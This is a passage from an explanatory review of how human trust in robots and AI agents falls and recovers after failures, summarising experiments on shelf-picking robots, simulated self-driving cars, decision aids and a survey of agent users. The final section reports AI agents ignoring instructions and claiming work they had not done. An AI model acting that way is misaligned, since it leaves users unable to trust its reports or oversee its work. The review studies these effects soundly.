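Steering by hand also seemed to damage high trust, which fell to low with probability 0.86. This estimate rests on few cases, because in the fitted model people with high trust steered by hand on only 9% of the deliveries to several rooms and never on the others. The order of events is also uncertain, since people may have taken the controls because something had already worried them. In that case, the model records the loss of trust one step late.

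The same doubt applies to the shelf ratings. In the linear model, an interruption lowers a rating of 6.4 to about 5.8, and two or three successes restore it. If interrupting itself lowers trust, each interruption makes the next one more likely. But students may have interrupted because they had just seen the arm move badly, in which case the interruption itself may not have lowered their trust.

A supervisor who has lost trust in the robot can come to rely on it again if she can watch it succeed without risking much. Moving bottles before the wine glass made this possible in the table-clearing experiment. A recording of the robot reaching around obstacles might also work, though she would have to believe that nobody had picked out the best attempts.

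### How trust recovered in experiments

Trust returned quickly in the simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, possibly because drivers in a self-driving car can watch it work without taking over. Drivers rated their trust eight times during each drive, including 10 and 90 seconds after each failure. In the drive with early failures, the car swerved twice, a little over two minutes apart. Trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over the next ratings until it fully recovered.

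Ten seconds of normal driving is little evidence that a car is safe. The drivers may have been responding to the second swerve ending as harmlessly as the first. The experimenters had also told them that each drive used a different version of the system, so they had no long experience with this version for the swerves to undermine.

Drivers also soon went back to watching their video, but that shows how closely they supervised the car rather than how willing they were to leave it in control. Ebinger and colleagues report how often people took the wheel in the sunny and rainy drives, but not in the drives with the swerves.

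Trust can also fail to rise when a system improves. In an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2024), people worked with an automated aid for 300 trials while its reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups, according to Holland, Perry and Neyedli's *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024). Performance still followed the aid's reliability, which suggested that people kept using it even as they trusted it less.

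Holland and colleagues repeated the design with 80 people and measured use of the aid directly. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose by 10 percentage points a block for one group and fell by 10 for the other. Trust ratings, taken every ten trials, did not change significantly in either group. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 percentage points a block when the aid was improving and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse. The difference between these trends was significant, though neither trend was significant alone.

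The aid's improvement was hard to see, which probably explains much of this. The images were 51% one colour and 49% the other, and Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing. A supervisor who sees each can land in the bin gets much better feedback. But when a system's work is hard to check, 250 trials of steady improvement may not raise reported trust at all.

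An explanation can speed up the recovery of trust. In *When Robots Say No*, people repeatedly rated their trust in a robot before and after it did something that broke that trust. By the last rating, trust had returned almost to its earlier level among people who had heard an explanation, averaging 7.89, compared with 6.21 among those who hadn't heard one.

The delivery experiment suggests that explanations restore trust less effectively than good performance does. A successful delivery restored low trust with probability 0.21. After a failure, a long explanation that also described the repair did so with probability 0.10, an apology with a promise did so with probability 0.04, and a short explanation or a denial never did. A denial was best at keeping trust that was still high, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using one when the robot was at fault.

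People also generally change their minds about AI slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires.

Slow updating makes recovery take more successes only if people respond fully to failures and weakly to successes. If they respond half as strongly to both, measured in log odds, a failure does half the damage and each success repairs half as much. In the earlier example, undoing a failure would still take three hard successes or 39 easy ones.

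Beliefs in that experiment also carried over between tasks. People whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. If the same were true of shelves, ten easy pick-ups would raise a supervisor's expectations at the next obstacle by only about a third as much as in the open. Some of the link may come from people who rate everything highly, which would make the true carry-over smaller.

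People may need very little evidence to rely on a system again when its task is simple and visible. In the bottle experiment by Violette and colleagues, 3% of those who had just seen a failure gave past success as a reason to bet on the robot, compared with 62% after two successes.

### A robot that asks for help until trust returns

Mangalindan and colleagues used their two-level model to plan when the robot should ask for help. Under the best plan, the robot never asks on an open shelf. At an obstacle, it asks until the estimated chance that the supervisor's trust is high passes 0.73. After that, it tries alone.

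They tested the plan on 20 new participants and analysed the data from 18. Each person supervised 40 pick-ups, half of them hard, with the robot that followed the plan and another 40 with a robot that never asked. The order was random. The median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second (p = 0.0007). On a 14-item questionnaire, trust averaged 44.0 before the experiment, 44.9 after supervising the robot that never asked and 50.7 after supervising the robot that did.

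The researchers describe the plan as building trust when trust is low. But the threshold is almost exactly what a robot would choose if it cared only about the current pick-up. Asking for help earns 1 point. An uninterrupted attempt at an obstacle earns 1.25 on average, and supervisors allow 94% of attempts in high trust and 43% in low trust, so trying is worth 1.18 points in the first case and 0.54 in the second. If b is the chance of high trust, the two choices are equal when

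1.18b + 0.54(1 − b) = 1

which gives b = 0.73 before rounding. Any future benefit from repairing trust seems to have had little effect on the plan.

Trust recovers more slowly when the robot asks than when it tries. In the model, a request at an obstacle restores low trust with probability 0.13, while an attempt does so with probability 0.29, even allowing for interruptions and failures. On average, trust returns after about eight hard pick-ups if the robot always asks and between three and four if it always tries. The supervisor doesn't get to see the robot succeed at an obstacle if it keeps asking or if she keeps interrupting it.

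The plan can have the robot make several requests before it tries again. If the estimated chance of high trust starts at 82% and the robot drops a can behind an obstacle, the estimate falls to about 62%, and three requests bring it back above the threshold. If the supervisor interrupts instead, it falls to about 30% and takes seven requests to recover. These recoveries depend on an estimate that asking repairs trust, which has a standard error of 0.17, so the supervisor may be as wary as before when the robot starts trying again.

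The improvement in scores is also larger than the model can explain. If the robots succeeded as often as in the first experiment, the robot that never asked should have earned about 76 points. No plan could have averaged more than 81, because even a supervisor who never interrupted would earn only 2.79 points per easy pick-up and 1.25 per hard one. The expected gain was therefore under 5 points, but the medians differed by 15. People may have interrupted the robot that never asked more often than the model predicts, or that robot may have dropped more cans by chance. The result is good evidence that people did better with a robot that sometimes asked, but weaker evidence that the model of trust explains the improvement.

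The later robot by Mangalindan and Srivastava used a different rule for asking for help at obstacles. If the supervisor's engagement in the ball-tracking task was below 5 out of 10, it asked regardless of her trust, because a supervisor who neglects the ball is probably watching the robot closely and about to interrupt. Otherwise, it asked only if her trust was low.

### How much trust is enough

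Regaining trust quickly is good only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose the gripper wears out and the robot's success rate on obstacles drops from 75% to 40%. If the two-level model still held, a wary supervisor would regain high trust after an average of 5.5 hard pick-ups, only slightly more than the 4.2 with a sound gripper. She would lose that trust again sooner, but until then each attempt she allowed would lose 1.2 points on average.

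Over-reliance is a particular risk when one impressive success restores most of the supervisor's trust, because the supervisor may then stop watching the open shelves, where a worn gripper can still drop things.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for sufficient trust instead, an approach they call "satisficing". The trust a team needs depends on the task and can change during a mission. A person may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building but not enough to let it fly near civilians. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it or give the person more control, so that the task needs less trust. When trust is higher than the robot deserves, the robot or a teammate can lower it, for example by warning that a task may be too difficult.

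In the shelf and delivery tasks, "enough" trust could mean rating the robot's chance of success high enough that relying on it is the better choice. On the shelves, a supervisor who puts that chance at 60% is already above the 57% needed to justify letting the robot try, so raising her estimate to the true 75% would gain nothing. In the delivery task, sending the robot is better than steering it by hand only if its chance of success is above 87%. Its real chance was 75%, so anyone who cared only about points was right to keep steering. No honest repair could have produced enough trust in that task, and the better remedy would have been a more reliable robot or a job with less at stake.

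Webb and Hunt have not yet shown that teams do better with their framework, which also needs a way to measure trust during a mission without stopping for questionnaires. A possible measure comes from their earlier experiment, in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in trust were correlated with how closely the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Tracking this match might give early warning that trust is falling, but a correlation in 22 people is weak evidence for deciding when a robot should act alone.

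Another difficulty is that someone has to set the required level. When outcomes are scored in points, that level can be calculated. But when a search robot has to choose between its assigned building and an injured civilian, Webb and Hunt think a person should decide, however much the team trusts the robot.

### Delegating to AI agents after a failure

People who hand work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, also have to decide whether to rely on them again after a failure. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting work the agent had not done. Each person read about five kinds, said whether they had experienced them, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to delegate again.

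People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined one, and they rated the failure as less serious. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to risks they have read about than to risks they have experienced.

The comparison probably overstates how well trust survives. Nearly everyone in the survey used agents often, so people who had given up after a bad failure were unlikely to take part. Respondents also reported what they intended to do, and the survey did not track what they delegated next.

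The answers about remedies are more informative because they show that people can rely on an agent again but in a different way. Among people who had experienced the failures, the most common long-term change was giving the agent clearer instructions (36% of remedies). Others checked its work by hand or restricted what it could do without asking. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix and began reviewing every change before accepting it, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. Measuring only how often this participant delegated would suggest a full recovery and miss the added reviewing.

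An agent's failures affect trust only if the user notices them. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people expected the kinds of failure they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. Some users may keep delegating after a serious failure because they never noticed it.
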